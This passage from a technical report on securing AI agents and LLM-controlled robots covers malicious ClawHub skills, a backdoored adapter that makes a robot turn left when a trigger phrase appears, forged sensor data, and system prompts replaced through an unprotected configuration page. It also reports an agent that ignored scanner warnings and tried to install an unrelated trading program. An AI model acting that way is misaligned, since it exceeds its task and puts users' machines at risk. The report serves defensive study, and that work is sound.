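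In *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the skill format makes such attacks easy. A skill's text consists of instructions, so the agent can't set part of it aside as data that it can safely refuse to obey. The user also approves a skill once and may never be asked again. In a December 2025 demonstration, researchers ran real ransomware through a skill that needed only one approval to read and write files, download code and open network connections.

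### Counting the malicious skills

Published counts of malicious plugins on ClawHub from February 2026 range from a few hundred to more than a thousand. They come from Koi, Antiy CERT and the blockchain-security company SlowMist, whose findings appear in BitDegree's *ClawHub Flooded with Malicious Plugins, SlowMist Issues Warning*.

| Count | Date in 2026 | Who counted | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
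| 341 of 2,857 | 1 February | Koi | Malicious skills among all those on ClawHub at the time |
| 1,184 | 5 February | Antiy CERT | Malicious packages ever uploaded, including those already removed |
| 472 | 9 February | SlowMist | Entries that its monitoring system flagged as high-risk |
| 824 of more than 10,700 | 16 February | Koi | Its running total after ClawHub had grown |

The largest figure is the second oldest, so these counts don't show a campaign growing from 341 to 1,184. Antiy CERT went through ClawHub's history, while Koi started from the skills available on the day of its audit. Uploading also continued after that audit. One account released 354 malicious skills on 31 January and had 677 by 5 February. SlowMist's "high-risk" is a looser label than "malicious", and different scanners use different criteria.

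Later papers repeat the figure of 1,184 but sometimes describe it inaccurately. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) presents it as the total that emerged as the investigation widened, although Antiy CERT had reached it eleven days before Koi got to 824. Li, Wu and colleagues write that the campaign "compromised" 1,184 skills, which suggests that attackers took over existing ones, but Antiy CERT describes packages that the attackers uploaded themselves.

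Estimates of the share of malicious skills vary even more. Koi's first audit gives 12%. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit of 2,556 skills, judged the 49 worst, or about 2%, to be likely malicious. Bitdefender found malicious content in about 17% of the skills it analysed from the first few weeks, according to Unit 42, the threat-research team of Palo Alto Networks. Part of the gap may come from when each team sampled, since ClawHub removed hundreds of skills in early February.

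A January 2026 study, cited by Li, Wu and colleagues, found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 42,447 skills. This percentage should not be confused with the figures above, because a vulnerability may be an honest mistake that an attacker could later exploit.

### The publishing rules that made it cheap

Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish skills on ClawHub, which didn't require a review first. Antiy CERT traces all 1,184 malicious packages to 12 accounts, two of which uploaded 1,067 of them. Once an account was a week old, an attacker could use it to publish another hundred skills with little extra effort.

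Removing them took more effort. After Koi's disclosure, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, added a way to report skills. ClawHub automatically hid a skill once three users had reported it, and each user could have up to 20 active reports. Unless a moderator stepped in, hiding the 354 skills that one account released on 31 January would have taken 1,062 reports from at least 54 people. On 5 February, 60 packages from another account were still available, with a total of 14,285 downloads.

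Earlier extension systems were stricter. Li, Wu and colleagues point out that in 2023 and 2024 OpenAI reviewed every ChatGPT plugin before listing it. Plugins also ran on their providers' servers and could perform only declared operations. Few people wrote or used them, and OpenAI closed the system in April 2024. Skills are much easier to write, which is a large part of their appeal, but it also means far more of them need checking. ClawHub had fewer than 2,000 skills in January 2026, and by April Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) covered nearly 50,000.

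ClawHub has tightened its rules since the campaign. According to an error message quoted in a user's publishing guide on ClawHub, a GitHub account must be at least 14 days old, so the minimum age seems to have doubled, which makes an attacker wait one more week. The marketplace also began scanning skills with VirusTotal and its own tool, ClawScan, and blocking downloads of those they flag as malicious.

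Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked. OpenClaw banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Five is a small number for a marketplace of that size, but these are only the skills one team found and reported, and others may have got through.

#### Copies that turn malicious later

A scan at publication can also miss malicious changes made later. In August 2026, the agent-security company Zenity reported on cloned skills, copies of existing skills that became malicious after people had started installing them. The first version of such a copy may contain nothing for a scanner to find. If the agent updates its skills automatically, the user's approval of the harmless version carries over to the harmful one.

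Attackers can reach large numbers of machines through skills. A campaign in July 2026, cited by Li, Wu and colleagues, reached more than 1.7 million installations and stole login keys and cloud credentials. The number of installations can exceed the number of users because the campaign's targets included CI runners, the machines that build and test software automatically, which often reinstall everything for each run. A company that ran 100 builds a day would add 3,000 installations in a month from a single project. Download counts are also a poor reason to trust a skill, since an attacker can inflate them with a script.

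### Tampered model weights

A hospital might download an adapter that helps its robot's model write reliable movement commands. In *From Prompt to Physical Action*, Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026) tested what a backdoored adapter could do to a robot that uses ROS 2.

The researchers added a backdoored adapter to each of four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and Mistral families. The backdoor was meant to make the model order a left turn whenever an instruction contained a certain phrase, whatever the user had asked for. They tested the models on a simulated robot and a small physical robot car. In their scenario, the attacker controls only the adapter and has no access to the hospital's network, its messages or its users' instructions.

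Xie and Wei-Kocsis counted an attack as successful if the robot turned left when the user had asked for a different movement. On average, the attack succeeded for 83% of the instructions that contained the phrase. The models carried out more than 93% of ordinary instructions correctly, and the robot still responded in less than a second. ROS 2 accepted the commands because they were in the right format and came from the right program.

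An attentive engineer might notice that the untampered system got nearly 100% of ordinary instructions right. But the hospital would have to compare the two systems to learn this, and some loss of accuracy is common after a model has been adjusted. Ordinary trials may never include the phrase. If it occurs in a share *q* of all instructions, the probability that *n* independent trials all miss it is

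$$(1 - q)^n$$

If one instruction in 1,000 contains the phrase, there is an 82% chance that none of 200 trial deliveries will include it. If one does, the hospital's staff will see a single wrong turn, which they might dismiss as a random error.

The researchers' defence, a second language model that checked each command, cut the attack success rate from 83% to about 20% without blocking many legitimate commands. It also raised the response time to 8 to 9 seconds, so a robot would spend well over a minute waiting during a ten-command delivery. Checking the whole plan before departure would be easier to tolerate, but it wouldn't catch a command that the model changed on the way.

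These results cover only short instructions with a few possible movements, and the timings exclude the DeepSeek model because its speed varied too much. They show that the attack works on a real machine, but not how many adapters in public collections contain a backdoor.

### What a vetting procedure would have caught

A company can reduce these risks by verifying who published a component, pinning its version, waiting before installing new releases, requiring proof of how it was built, running it in isolation and scanning its code and text. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each step would have worked in five of the cases above. The adapter is the one from the experiment, treated as if a stranger had put it online.

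| Step | `postmark-mcp` | ClawHavoc skills | Cloned skills | Cline release | Backdoored adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the publisher | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No | Yes, if strangers are excluded |
| Pin the version | If pinned before 1.0.16 | No | If pinned before the change | If pinned before the release | No |
| Wait 14 days | Yes | Mostly | If someone raises the alarm in time | Yes | Unlikely |
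| Require build provenance | If tied to Postmark's source code | No | If tied to the original's source code | If normal releases had it | No |
| Run in isolation | No | Only what runs inside | Limits the harm | Limits the harm | No |
| Scan code and text | Code only | Often | Only after the change | Probably | No |

No single step in the table covers every column, and the adapter gets past nearly all of the steps. The table starts with the steps that take the least effort, which would have prevented much of the damage.

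#### The publisher

Anyone vetting `postmark-mcp` needed to check whether Postmark had released it. Postmark had never published its MCP server on npm, and its official documentation didn't list the package. Checking whether the publisher looked respectable would not have exposed the package. Koi found that the publisher was a software engineer with a real name and a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects, and the npm account had 31 other packages.

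A reviewer should start at the vendor's own website and follow its link to the package, instead of searching the registry for a familiar name. This protects against the fake Claude Code extension and the 29 ClawHavoc skills whose names imitated ClawHub's own tool. It also exposes a cloned skill, because the clone and the original have different owners.

A person should do this check, or ordinary code should do it using a list that people have approved. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) describes a test session in which an agent confused the ClawHub registry with an npm package called `clawdhub` and installed the package on the machine.

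Verifying the publisher would not have helped with Cline, where the harmful release appeared under the right name in the right place. Many useful skills also come from individuals whom nobody can vouch for. Li, Wu and colleagues quote Anthropic's advice to install skills only from trusted sources, which leaves the company installing them to decide whom to trust. When the author is unknown, having an employee write a similar skill may be quicker than investigating the author.

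#### Pinned versions and delayed releases

Pinning a component to an approved version protects against malicious code added in later versions. A company that had approved only version 1.0.15 of `postmark-mcp` would never have run the malicious line added later, but one that first installed the package a few days later could have pinned the malicious version. Pinning would also have done little against ClawHavoc, where the typical skill was malicious from its first release. The pin has to cover everything the package installs or fetches, since an unchanged package can still fetch the latest version of something else.

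A pinned version has to be updated sooner or later, and waiting before adopting a new release gives other people time to find problems first. The delay protects the company if it is longer than the time between the release and a public warning. That time was about eight hours for the Cline release, about a day for most of the ClawHavoc skills, and eight days for `postmark-mcp`. A company with a seven-day delay would have admitted `postmark-mcp` version 1.0.16 on 24 September, one day before the warning, while a 14-day delay would have kept it safe.

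Koi reports that its software flagged the malicious version as soon as it appeared, so most of those eight days passed after the first detection. A company that subscribes to such a service might learn of a problem earlier. Delaying installation helps only if someone else examines new releases in the meantime. It offers little protection against a backdoored adapter, which could stay in a public collection for a year without anyone typing the trigger phrase.

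Delays also hold back security fixes. When a vendor announces an urgent fix, a reviewer can read the changes and let that release through early. The reviewer should confirm the announcement on the vendor's website, because an attacker with a stolen publishing token can call any release an urgent fix.

#### Build provenance

Build provenance is a signed record of where a package came from. A build service builds the package from source code and signs a statement that names the repository, the exact version of the code and the hash of the package. Before installing the package, the company's software checks the signature, compares the package's hash with the one in the statement and confirms that the code came from the expected repository.

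A thief who has only a publishing token can upload a package but can't make the build service sign a false record. The Cline release would have failed this check if Cline's normal releases carried provenance and the user's software required it. The publisher of `postmark-mcp` could have obtained a valid record for a package built from a personal repository. Only the last part of the check, which requires the code to come from Postmark's repository, would have rejected that package.

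Provenance doesn't show whether the source code is harmless. The ClawHavoc attackers could have published their instructions in a public repository and signed a truthful record of them. Most skills have no build step, so the nearest equivalent to provenance is the repository, path and hash that the inventory already records.

For a model, a useful record would have to name the base model, the training data and the program used for training. Someone would still have to inspect the data, because Xie and Wei-Kocsis's attacker hides the backdoor there. A hospital with the necessary skills could instead take the base model from its original developer and train an adapter on examples its own staff had reviewed. It would still have to trust the base model's developer, but it would no longer depend on a stranger's adapter.

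#### Isolation

Running a component in isolation means giving it an environment without private files, saved passwords or unrestricted network access. A script that tries to steal passwords will then find none, and an unexpected program such as the one in the Cline release stays off the developer's machine. For installation scripts, a disposable environment is often enough, and some companies disable them.

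In the ClawHavoc cases, sandboxing the agent doesn't help because the user pastes the command into a terminal on the real machine. A company can partly address this by requiring the same approval for a skill's prerequisites as for the skill itself. Employees who lack permission to install programs are protected even if they forget this rule.

`postmark-mcp` would have behaved normally in most sandboxes. The server has to contact Postmark to send mail, and the hidden copy went out in the same request as the legitimate message, so a filter that allowed connections only to Postmark would have let it through. A reviewer could have found the copy by sending a test message and checking the recipients in Postmark's own log. The tool's confirmation would not have revealed it, since it mentioned only the intended recipient.

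It's hard to know how tightly to confine a skill, because the format doesn't require skills to declare what they need. Li, Wu and colleagues note that confinement also depends on the product. The same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers but can have all the user's privileges in Claude Code, which has since gained optional isolation modes.

Hossain and colleagues examined 261,891 lines of logs and found that nearly all the harmful behaviour they confirmed used a few powerful functions: running commands, writing files, installing skills and starting further agents. Tools that only read information produced almost none. A skill that turns meeting minutes into action items needs none of these powerful functions, and making them unavailable to it prevents any model from misusing them there. The experiments mostly used GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model, so the exact counts are weak evidence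 about current agents.

#### Scanning code and prose

Scanners built for conventional malware look for harmful code, but a ClawHavoc skill might consist entirely of text. Hossain and colleagues compared scanners on 100 skills from ClawHub, of which they classed 78 as malicious and 22 as harmless. The table shows how many skills ClawHub's two scanners flagged.

| Type of problem | Skills | Flagged by ClawScan | Flagged by VirusTotal |
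|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Running unintended commands | 27 | 13 | 9 |
| Prompt injection | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| Unsafe handling of files | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| False entries in the agent's memory | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Leaking data | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Fetching unchecked software | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Exceeding permissions | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| All malicious skills | 78 | 29 | 15 |
| Harmless skills | 22 | 1 | 2 |

ClawScan flagged 37% of the malicious skills and VirusTotal flagged 19%. Both did worst on skills whose harm lay in their wording. A language model given a few examples did better, flagging 52 of 69 malicious skills, including 13 of the 19 with prompt injection. It also wrongly flagged two of the harmless skills.

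OpenClaw's documentation defines a "clean" result as one where the scan found no blocking issue. We can use Bayes' rule to estimate how many skills with a clean result are malicious. Suppose 12% of all skills are malicious, as in Koi's first audit, and ClawScan performs as it did in the benchmark, where it passed 63% of malicious skills and 95% of harmless ones. Then about 8% of the skills it passes are malicious. The real share of malicious skills on ClawHub today may be much lower than 12%, but the scan would still reduce it by only about a third.

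The benchmark may be unfair to the two scanners because some of its categories cover carelessness as well as malice. For example, Hossain and colleagues fault a skill for the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu because it stores users' text without checking it. VirusTotal is designed to find malware, so passing a skill that is only badly written isn't obviously a mistake. A company would still want to know about the weakness, but OpenClaw doesn't maintain or repair other people's skills, so the company would have to raise it with the skill's author.

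The researchers' own tool has a language model read each skill, then runs the suspicious ones in a sandbox. It flagged all 78 malicious skills and none of the harmless ones. That result depends on which language model the tool uses. When the team tried four models on the same set of skills, the share flagged ranged from 35% to 95%. If this set was the benchmark's 100 skills, the model that flagged 95% must have wrongly flagged at least 17 harmless ones, and the model that flagged 35% must have missed at least 43 malicious ones.

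Scanners of both kinds are still worth running because they take little effort to run and catch different things. A reviewer should read each update as a list of changes, as with tool definitions. The malicious line in `postmark-mcp` contained a fixed email address and would have been hard to overlook in such a list. A scanner that reads only tool definitions would have passed every version of the package. The company should automatically reject archives that the scanner can't open. It also has to vet the scanner, since Koi found fake security-scanning skills among the later ClawHavoc uploads.

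A warning has no effect if the agent can ignore it. Hossain and colleagues installed a skill called `update` that both of ClawHub's scanners had marked as suspicious, and asked an agent running on Claude Sonnet for a routine version check. Over about half an hour, the agent made at least 22 tool calls and tried to install an unrelated trading program. The installation failed because the agent lacked administrator rights, but the agent carried on for another seven minutes. The installation would have succeeded on a machine that grants those rights without a password, as many automated build systems do. The scan result should therefore go to the software that controls installation, which can refuse a flagged skill before the agent loads it.

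## Authenticating messages to the robot and its model

Even if a hospital vets every program on its robot, an attacker could still take control of the robot over the network. The programs exchange messages, and a program that can't check who sent a message will act on anything in the right format. The table shows what an attacker could do with messages on the way to Station 101.

| Message | What an attacker could do | What the model could do about it |
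|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings sent to the model | Invent an obstacle or hide a real one | Compare them with other information, if it has any |
| The cloud model's reply | Replace a safe plan with a dangerous one | Nothing, because it has already answered |
| Commands to the motors | Drive the robot | Nothing, because they don't pass through the model |
| Changes to the robot's configuration | Replace the model's system prompt | Very little, because the new prompt ranks above the user's requests |

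### False readings from the laser scanner

In June 2026, Nima Dorzhiev of Pennsylvania State University reported a test of forged sensor readings on the simulated TurtleBot3 in *RIPA*. The robot ran ROS 2 with security off, which is the default, so any program on its network could publish to `/scan`. A program sorted the scanner's 360 distance readings into eight directions and described in words how close the nearest obstacle was in each. The model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, received this description in its system prompt and chose whether to go forward, turn left or stop.

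The attacking program published invented readings ten times a second.

| Forged readings | Model's choice | Runs |
|---|---|---:|
| Obstacle 0.3 metres ahead, all other directions clear | Turn left | 30 of 30 |
| Obstacles at 0.3 metres in all eight directions | Stop | 30 of 30 |
| Clear ahead, obstacles in the other seven directions | Stop | 30 of 30 |

The attack worked in all 90 runs, but this doesn't show that the model reasoned badly. Turning away from an obstacle is the right response to the first set of readings. The prompt apparently contained no camera image or earlier scan, so the model had nothing to compare the readings with. Dorzhiev expected a 100% success rate because whoever controls `/scan` controls that part of the prompt. The 30 runs of each test were nearly repeats of one another because the model's random variation was turned off.

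A real robot might be harder to fool because its scanner would keep publishing to the same topic, and those readings would contradict the forged ones. The simulator supplied no genuine scanner readings during these tests. But the tests only made the robot turn or stop, and none of them hid a real obstacle, which would be more dangerous.

Dorzhiev acknowledges that the same attacker could have published to `/cmd_vel` and driven the robot directly. He argues that forged readings are harder to detect, because the robot's log then shows a sensible reaction to an obstacle. A safety monitor that accepts any command the model has issued would let the movement through. An engineer who investigated afterwards might replace the scanner and leave the intruder on the network. The hospital therefore has good reason to authenticate sensor readings as well as motor commands. The text filter Dorzhiev also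 tested doesn't help, because it checks only the user's messages.

### Between the robot and its cloud model

Shaikh, Varol and Virkki (2025), in *From Prompts to Motors*, studied an attacker positioned between a robot vacuum cleaner and its cloud model. They built a simulation, then a tabletop version, and then a working robot from a commercial vacuum cleaner. A Raspberry Pi, a small computer, connected the robot to ChatGPT, and vision software identified nearby objects. They tried two attacks on the robot's requests and two on the model's replies, across three ChatGPT models.

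The attacks overrode motor commands and gave the user false feedback. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with a model that orders the vacuum cleaner to stop. Before the order reaches the motors, the attacker replaces it with an order to continue. The attacker could also send the user a false message that the robot had stopped.

All three models are now old. A newer model might notice a contradiction in an altered request, but using one would make no difference to an altered reply.

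Connections to cloud models normally use TLS, the protocol that protects websites. The robot checks the provider's certificate, then both sides encrypt and authenticate everything they send. An attacker on the robot's Wi-Fi can't change a message without causing an error unless there is another weakness. For example, a developer may have turned off certificate checks while building a prototype and never turned them back on. A relay that decrypts messages before passing them on also gives an attacker an opportunity to change them.

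The hospital robot's nearby server is such a relay. TLS protects the model's plan only as far as that server, so the wireless link to the robot needs its own protection.

Nagaraja and colleagues consider an attacker who reads messages without changing them. An eavesdropper on the connection to the cloud could collect descriptions of the ward, coordinates and the session history, so the hospital needs encryption as well as authentication. Neither can stop someone from flooding the connection until no plans get through, so the robot also needs a safe way to stop, or to finish its delivery, when the cloud model is unavailable.

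### A configuration page without a password

An attacker doesn't have to intercept messages if the robot lets strangers change its settings. Akingbola, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots*, found this problem in the Reachy Mini Lite, a small consumer robot made by Pollen Robotics. The robot connects to a PC, where a program lets the owner use a browser to edit the robot's "personality", which is mainly its system prompt. When the owner turned on this browser interface, the program accepted changes from any device on the local network without asking for a password.

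The researchers first tried to manipulate the model through conversation, using 11 prompts meant to extract its instructions, bypass its safety rules or misuse its tools, among other things. They counted all 11 as failures. Then they replaced the system prompt through the configuration interface, once from the PC and once from another device on the network. Both attempts worked in under two seconds. The robot answered in French after one and in Spanish after the other, and the new personality remained after a restart.

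Eleven failures and two successes are too few to estimate how often either kind of attack works, and the team presents the prompts only as a limited check. In one of the failures, the model accepted a false claim that the speaker was an administrator and stored it in the robot's long-term memory. Nothing harmful followed in that session, but a later session might retrieve the claim. Despite the small sample, the configuration attack shows that a model's resistance to prompts doesn't protect the system prompt from being replaced.

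Keeping strangers off the Wi-Fi would not fully solve the problem. A malicious website could save a new personality through the browser of someone on the network, although the browser blocked the request to activate it. Some wireless networks prevent devices from contacting one another, which would have stopped the attack from the second device, but a malicious program on the PC could still have changed the prompt.

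The tests covered one robot running one version of its software, and the researchers didn't try to misuse its camera, microphone or motors. To find out whether other developers make the same mistake, they examined 59 public code repositories and found 12 genuine applications for robots or similar agents. They could still read the code of 11, and 10 of these let anyone who could reach them change something without authentication. Most were student or hobby projects, so the result is weak evidence about commercial robots.

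Akingbola and colleagues recommend that the program require a secret token for every change and accept connections only from its own PC unless the owner decides otherwise. It should also reject requests from other websites and notify the owner of each change. The hospital should protect the system prompt at least as well as a tool definition, including by storing a hash of the approved text.

### How one command is authenticated

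Many protocols detect accidental damage to a message by adding a checksum, a number calculated from the message's content. This doesn't stop an attacker, who can change the message and calculate a new checksum. A message authentication code is similar, but calculating it also requires a secret key.

Suppose the hospital's server and its robot share a key *K*, which an engineer installed on both. The server sends a command *m* with five fields:

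| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Sender | Ward server |
| Recipient | Robot 7 |
| Command | Go to Station 101 |
| Sequence number | 418 |
| Expiry | 10:00:05 |

The server calculates the code

$$t = \text{MAC}_K(m)$$

and sends *m* and *t* together. The robot then takes these steps:

1. It calculates the code for the message it received, using its own copy of *K*, and compares the result with *t*.
2. It checks that the message names an authorized sender and that the recipient is Robot 7.
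3. It checks that the sequence number is higher than the last one it accepted from this sender.
4. It checks that the expiry time hasn't passed.
5. It stores the new sequence number and carries out the command.

An attacker who wants to send the robot to Station 140 can write a convincing message with the sequence number 419. Without *K*, the attacker has to guess the code. If the code is 128 bits long, each guess has about a one in 3.4 × 10³⁸ chance of being correct, so the forgery fails at step 1.

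Altering the real message fails at the same step. If someone changes Station 101 to Station 110 in transit, the code the robot calculates for the altered text doesn't match the one the server sent.

In a replay attack, the attacker sends an exact copy of a genuine message, including its correct code. The copy passes steps 1 and 2, but the robot rejects it at step 3 because it has already accepted number 418. Without the sequence number, anyone who had recorded the command could make the robot repeat it until the command expired.

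The expiry time stops delayed messages that the sequence number check would accept. An attacker might block the original message and release it ten minutes later, when a patient is lying on a trolley in the corridor. If no later command has arrived, number 418 still passes the sequence check, but the robot rejects the message because it has expired.

The robot has to check the code before it stores the sequence number. Otherwise, an attacker could send a forgery numbered 999,999 and make the robot reject the server's real commands from then on. The robot also has to remember the last number through a restart, or an attacker could replay a recorded message that hasn't expired.

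Expiry times depend on the robot's clock, which an attacker may be able to set back. The robot can avoid this by sending the server a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and accepting a command only if the authenticated message includes that number. This requires an extra exchange of messages, which is fine for an order to start a delivery but would be awkward for speed commands that arrive many times a second.

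#### Shared keys and signatures

Anyone with *K* can both check a code and create one. If every program on the robot shared the same key, the program that reads the battery level could issue commands in the server's name. Giving each pair of programs its own key solves this but takes a lot of keys. With *n* programs, the number is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

which comes to 66 for 12 programs.

With digital signatures, each sender needs only one private key, because the public key that verifies signatures can't create them. The robot learns which public key belongs to the server from a certificate signed by an authority that the hospital controls. Signatures take longer to calculate than authentication codes, so many systems use certificates when two programs connect and then switch to a temporary shared key. A signature can also protect a whole mission, such as the nurse's order.

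### What ROS 2's security extension provides

ROS 2 usually passes messages through the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a messaging standard with an optional security extension. *SROS2* (2022) presents tools for setting up this extension. They create certificate authorities for the robot, then give a key pair and certificate to each enclave, which is a program or group of programs that share credentials. A permissions file determines which topics the enclave may publish or receive. By default, the tools also turn on encryption for all DDS traffic.

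*Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy* (DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar, 2019) describes how two programs, when they connect, check each other's certificates and agree on a temporary secret, which they use to exchange session keys. Each protected message then carries an authentication code. The robot's owner can choose whether to encrypt the content as well, and how much of each message to protect.

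On the hospital robot, the scanner's driver would have permission to publish to `/scan`, and only the navigation software could publish to `/cmd_vel`. The robot would then have rejected the forged readings in *RIPA* if they came from an unknown computer on the network, because that computer would have no certificate. An attacker who took over the scanner's driver could still publish false readings but couldn't send speed commands directly to the wheels.

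The tools can also work out the necessary permissions by observing a running robot. This saves a lot of time, but if a malicious program is already running, the tools could include its topics in the proposed permissions. An engineer should compare these permissions with the component inventory before signing them.

#### Why owners leave it off

ROS 2's security extension is off by default, and Dorzhiev describes leaving it off as common practice. He gives no count, so the share of working robots that use it is unclear.

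Setting it up takes effort. Each enclave needs a key, a certificate and a list of permissions, and each new topic may require a change to that list. If an engineer forgets to make the change, a program stops receiving data and the robot appears to be broken. This makes it tempting to turn security off during development, and a robot can easily go into service with it still off.

Security also adds some delay. DiLuoffo and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which it slowed messages and reduced the amount of data that programs could exchange. According to Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, a delay of 50 milliseconds can make a four-legged robot miss a step on the stairs but would hardly affect a wheeled robot. An authentication code normally takes far less time than that to calculate, so speed is a poor reason to leave the hospital robot unprotected. Encrypting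 several camera streams on a weak processor could be a problem, but the owner could authenticate those streams without encrypting them.

### When an attacker has the keys

All of these checks depend on the keys being secret. Once installed, the trojanized SROS2 security package built by Sakib and colleagues stole the robot's credentials, including the keys it was supposed to manage. An attacker with a stolen key can calculate a correct code, choose a new sequence number and set a future expiry time, so the message passes every check.

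In 2019, DiLuoffo and colleagues showed two other ways around ROS 2's security. They replaced OpenSSL, the library that performed the cryptography, with an altered copy that recorded keys and decrypted messages. The test programs kept communicating as usual. This attack requires enough access to replace a system library, which an ordinary program shouldn't have.

Their other attack changed a configuration file that specified where the security software would find its certificates, keys and permissions. Nothing checked this file for tampering, so an attacker could substitute different credentials. The software would then run all its checks correctly, but against an authority the attacker had chosen. The researchers used versions of ROS 2 and OpenSSL that are now old, and newer products may protect the file better. They recommended that the operating system check the hashes of both the library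 and the configuration file while the robot is running.

A separate security chip can hold a private key so that software can't copy it. An intruder who controls the robot may still be able to make the chip sign messages, but only until the hospital removes the intruder. An intruder who has copied a key can keep signing messages from elsewhere until the hospital revokes the certificate and every robot stops accepting it.

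Separate keys for each robot limit the damage from a theft. If the hospital's 12 robots shared one key, a thief who opened a single robot in a storeroom could command the other 11. Sabouri contrasts Boston Dynamics' Spot, which has separate keys for each device, with Unitree's robots, where weaknesses have affected credentials across whole fleets. This comparison relies on public documents and disclosed flaws, so it may miss protections that the manufacturers haven't described. Gong and colleagues warn that even one false status message can spread failures through a group of cooperating robots.

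### MAVLink and drones

If the hospital also sent blood samples by drone, the drone would probably receive its commands through MAVLink. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) describes MAVLink as the common operator interface of PX4 and ArduPilot, two major open-source autopilots. Operators use it to upload missions, change flight settings and define where a drone may fly. MAVLink messages carry a checksum, but it doesn't identify the sender.

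The first version of MAVLink has no authentication. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) explains that someone within radio range could imitate the ground station and send the drone to other coordinates. The attacker could also forge the regular status messages that show the connection is working, which would help hide the takeover. This conclusion comes from analysis of the protocol and software, not test flights.

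MAVLink 2 added message signing, but it is optional and operators often leave it off. According to *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026), all devices on a MAVLink network share one key when signing is on. The "signature" is therefore a shared-key authentication code, and any device with the key can imitate the ground station. Signing also doesn't encrypt messages, so an eavesdropper can still read the drone's position and commands.

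Some drone radios encrypt their link separately, again with one fixed key for all radios on the network. Messages still need signing because this encryption doesn't protect them on the rest of their route. *When Connectivity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this with a drone controlled over a 5G mobile network. The network protected the radio link, but the attacker controlled the base station and altered a command there after decryption. The drone carried out the altered command while the session looked normal at the ground station.

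The operator should therefore calculate the authentication code at the ground station and have the drone's autopilot check it. A compromised base station could still delay or block the command, but it couldn't change the destination without the key. The hospital robot needs the same arrangement if its commands pass through Wi-Fi equipment that an outside contractor manages.

### When an authenticated sender is wrong

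Authentication shows that a message came from someone with the right key and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the message is true or the command sensible. *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (2025) considers a compromised ground station, perhaps controlled by a disgruntled employee, which sends commands that look harmless one at a time but can still damage the drone. Signatures don't help because the drone accepts this ground station. The paper proposes checking at run time whether messages follow the protocol's rules, which can limit what even an accepted sender can do.

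Shen and colleagues demonstrated the problem with sensor data on a real Franka robot arm. They assumed its owner had installed a compromised third-party package. The malicious code ran with ordinary user privileges and changed messages inside the sending program, before ROS 2's security software processed them. That software then authenticated and delivered the false data as usual, so the attacker didn't need to steal a key or break any encryption.

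The attack succeeded in all 100 trials of a pick-and-place task with ROS 2's security on and in all 100 with it off. The robot arm made unauthorized movements while the operator's screen showed the task proceeding normally.

The researchers also tested four automatic checks on the arm's reported position, speed and force. The fake data got past them in 87% to 100% of trials. Producing that data required a detailed simulation of the arm, including small vibrations. Cruder data failed several of the checks, so a less skilled attacker might still be caught. The checks also had no independent view of the arm, such as one from a camera connected to a separate computer, which would have been much harder to fake.

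Shen and colleagues recommend signing each reading at the sensor. A small protected processor would add a sequence number and a signature before the reading reached the robot's main computer. Malicious software on that computer could still withhold a reading, but it couldn't alter or replay one without detection. The signature has to stay with the reading until a trustworthy program checks it. On the hospital robot, the program that turns scanner readings into text would also need protection, because the sensor's signature doesn't cover the sentence "corridor clear".

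A signed reading can still mislead if someone gives the sensor false input. A camera can sign an unaltered image of a false direction sign, and a microphone can sign a recording of a false alarm. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) studies attackers who halt a robot with short spoken warnings such as "stop immediately". The model obeys because it has learned to act on safety warnings. Filtering out these words would prevent the attack, but the robot would then not stop for a nurse who shouted them because a patient was in its path.

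The hospital can't give every patient and visitor a key. It could let anyone stop the robot but require an authenticated command to change its destination. A prankster could then delay the package but not send it to another ward.

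## Protecting firmware and updates

Authentication protects a command to the hospital robot only until it reaches the motor board. Firmware on the board then turns the requested speed into current for the motors, so whoever controls that firmware can make the motors do something other than what was commanded. This happens after the model, and any software that checks its plan, have finished running.

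### Why firmware has the last word

A motor board often limits each speed command before carrying it out:

$$v_{\text{out}} = \min(v_{\text{command}}, v_{\max})$$

Suppose the hospital robot normally travels at its limit of 0.5 metres per second. Altered firmware could raise the limit to 2 metres per second and multiply every command by four. A robot that takes a time *t* to react and then brakes at a constant rate *b* travels

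$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

before it stops. If *t* is 0.1 seconds and *b* is 1 metre per second squared, the stopping distance grows from about 18 centimetres to 2.2 metres, although the model's plan hasn't changed.

The same board usually measures how fast the wheels turn. With altered firmware, it could drive the robot at 2 metres per second but report 0.5, and the delivery would look ordinary in the robot's log. A camera or laser scanner might still reveal the true speed, unless someone has altered its firmware too.

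Feng and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls a low-level controller can override the model's commands, turn off the motor limits and defeat collision avoidance. Malicious firmware can also survive a restart, and reinstalling ROS 2 or changing the model wouldn't remove it.

### Ten flaws in the Unitree Go2

The Chinese company Unitree makes comparatively cheap legged robots. For their December 2025 study of its Go2 robot dog, Huang and colleagues recorded Bluetooth traffic, took apart the phone app's code, tested the cloud service and connected to the robot's hardware ports. They found ten flaws and sorted them into three layers.

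| Layer | Flaw | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and control | All robots share one encryption key for setup | Read or forge setup messages |
| Sensors and control | The setup handshake is a fixed text | Pass for the official app |
| Sensors and control | The shared key also protects the Wi-Fi password | Join the owner's network |
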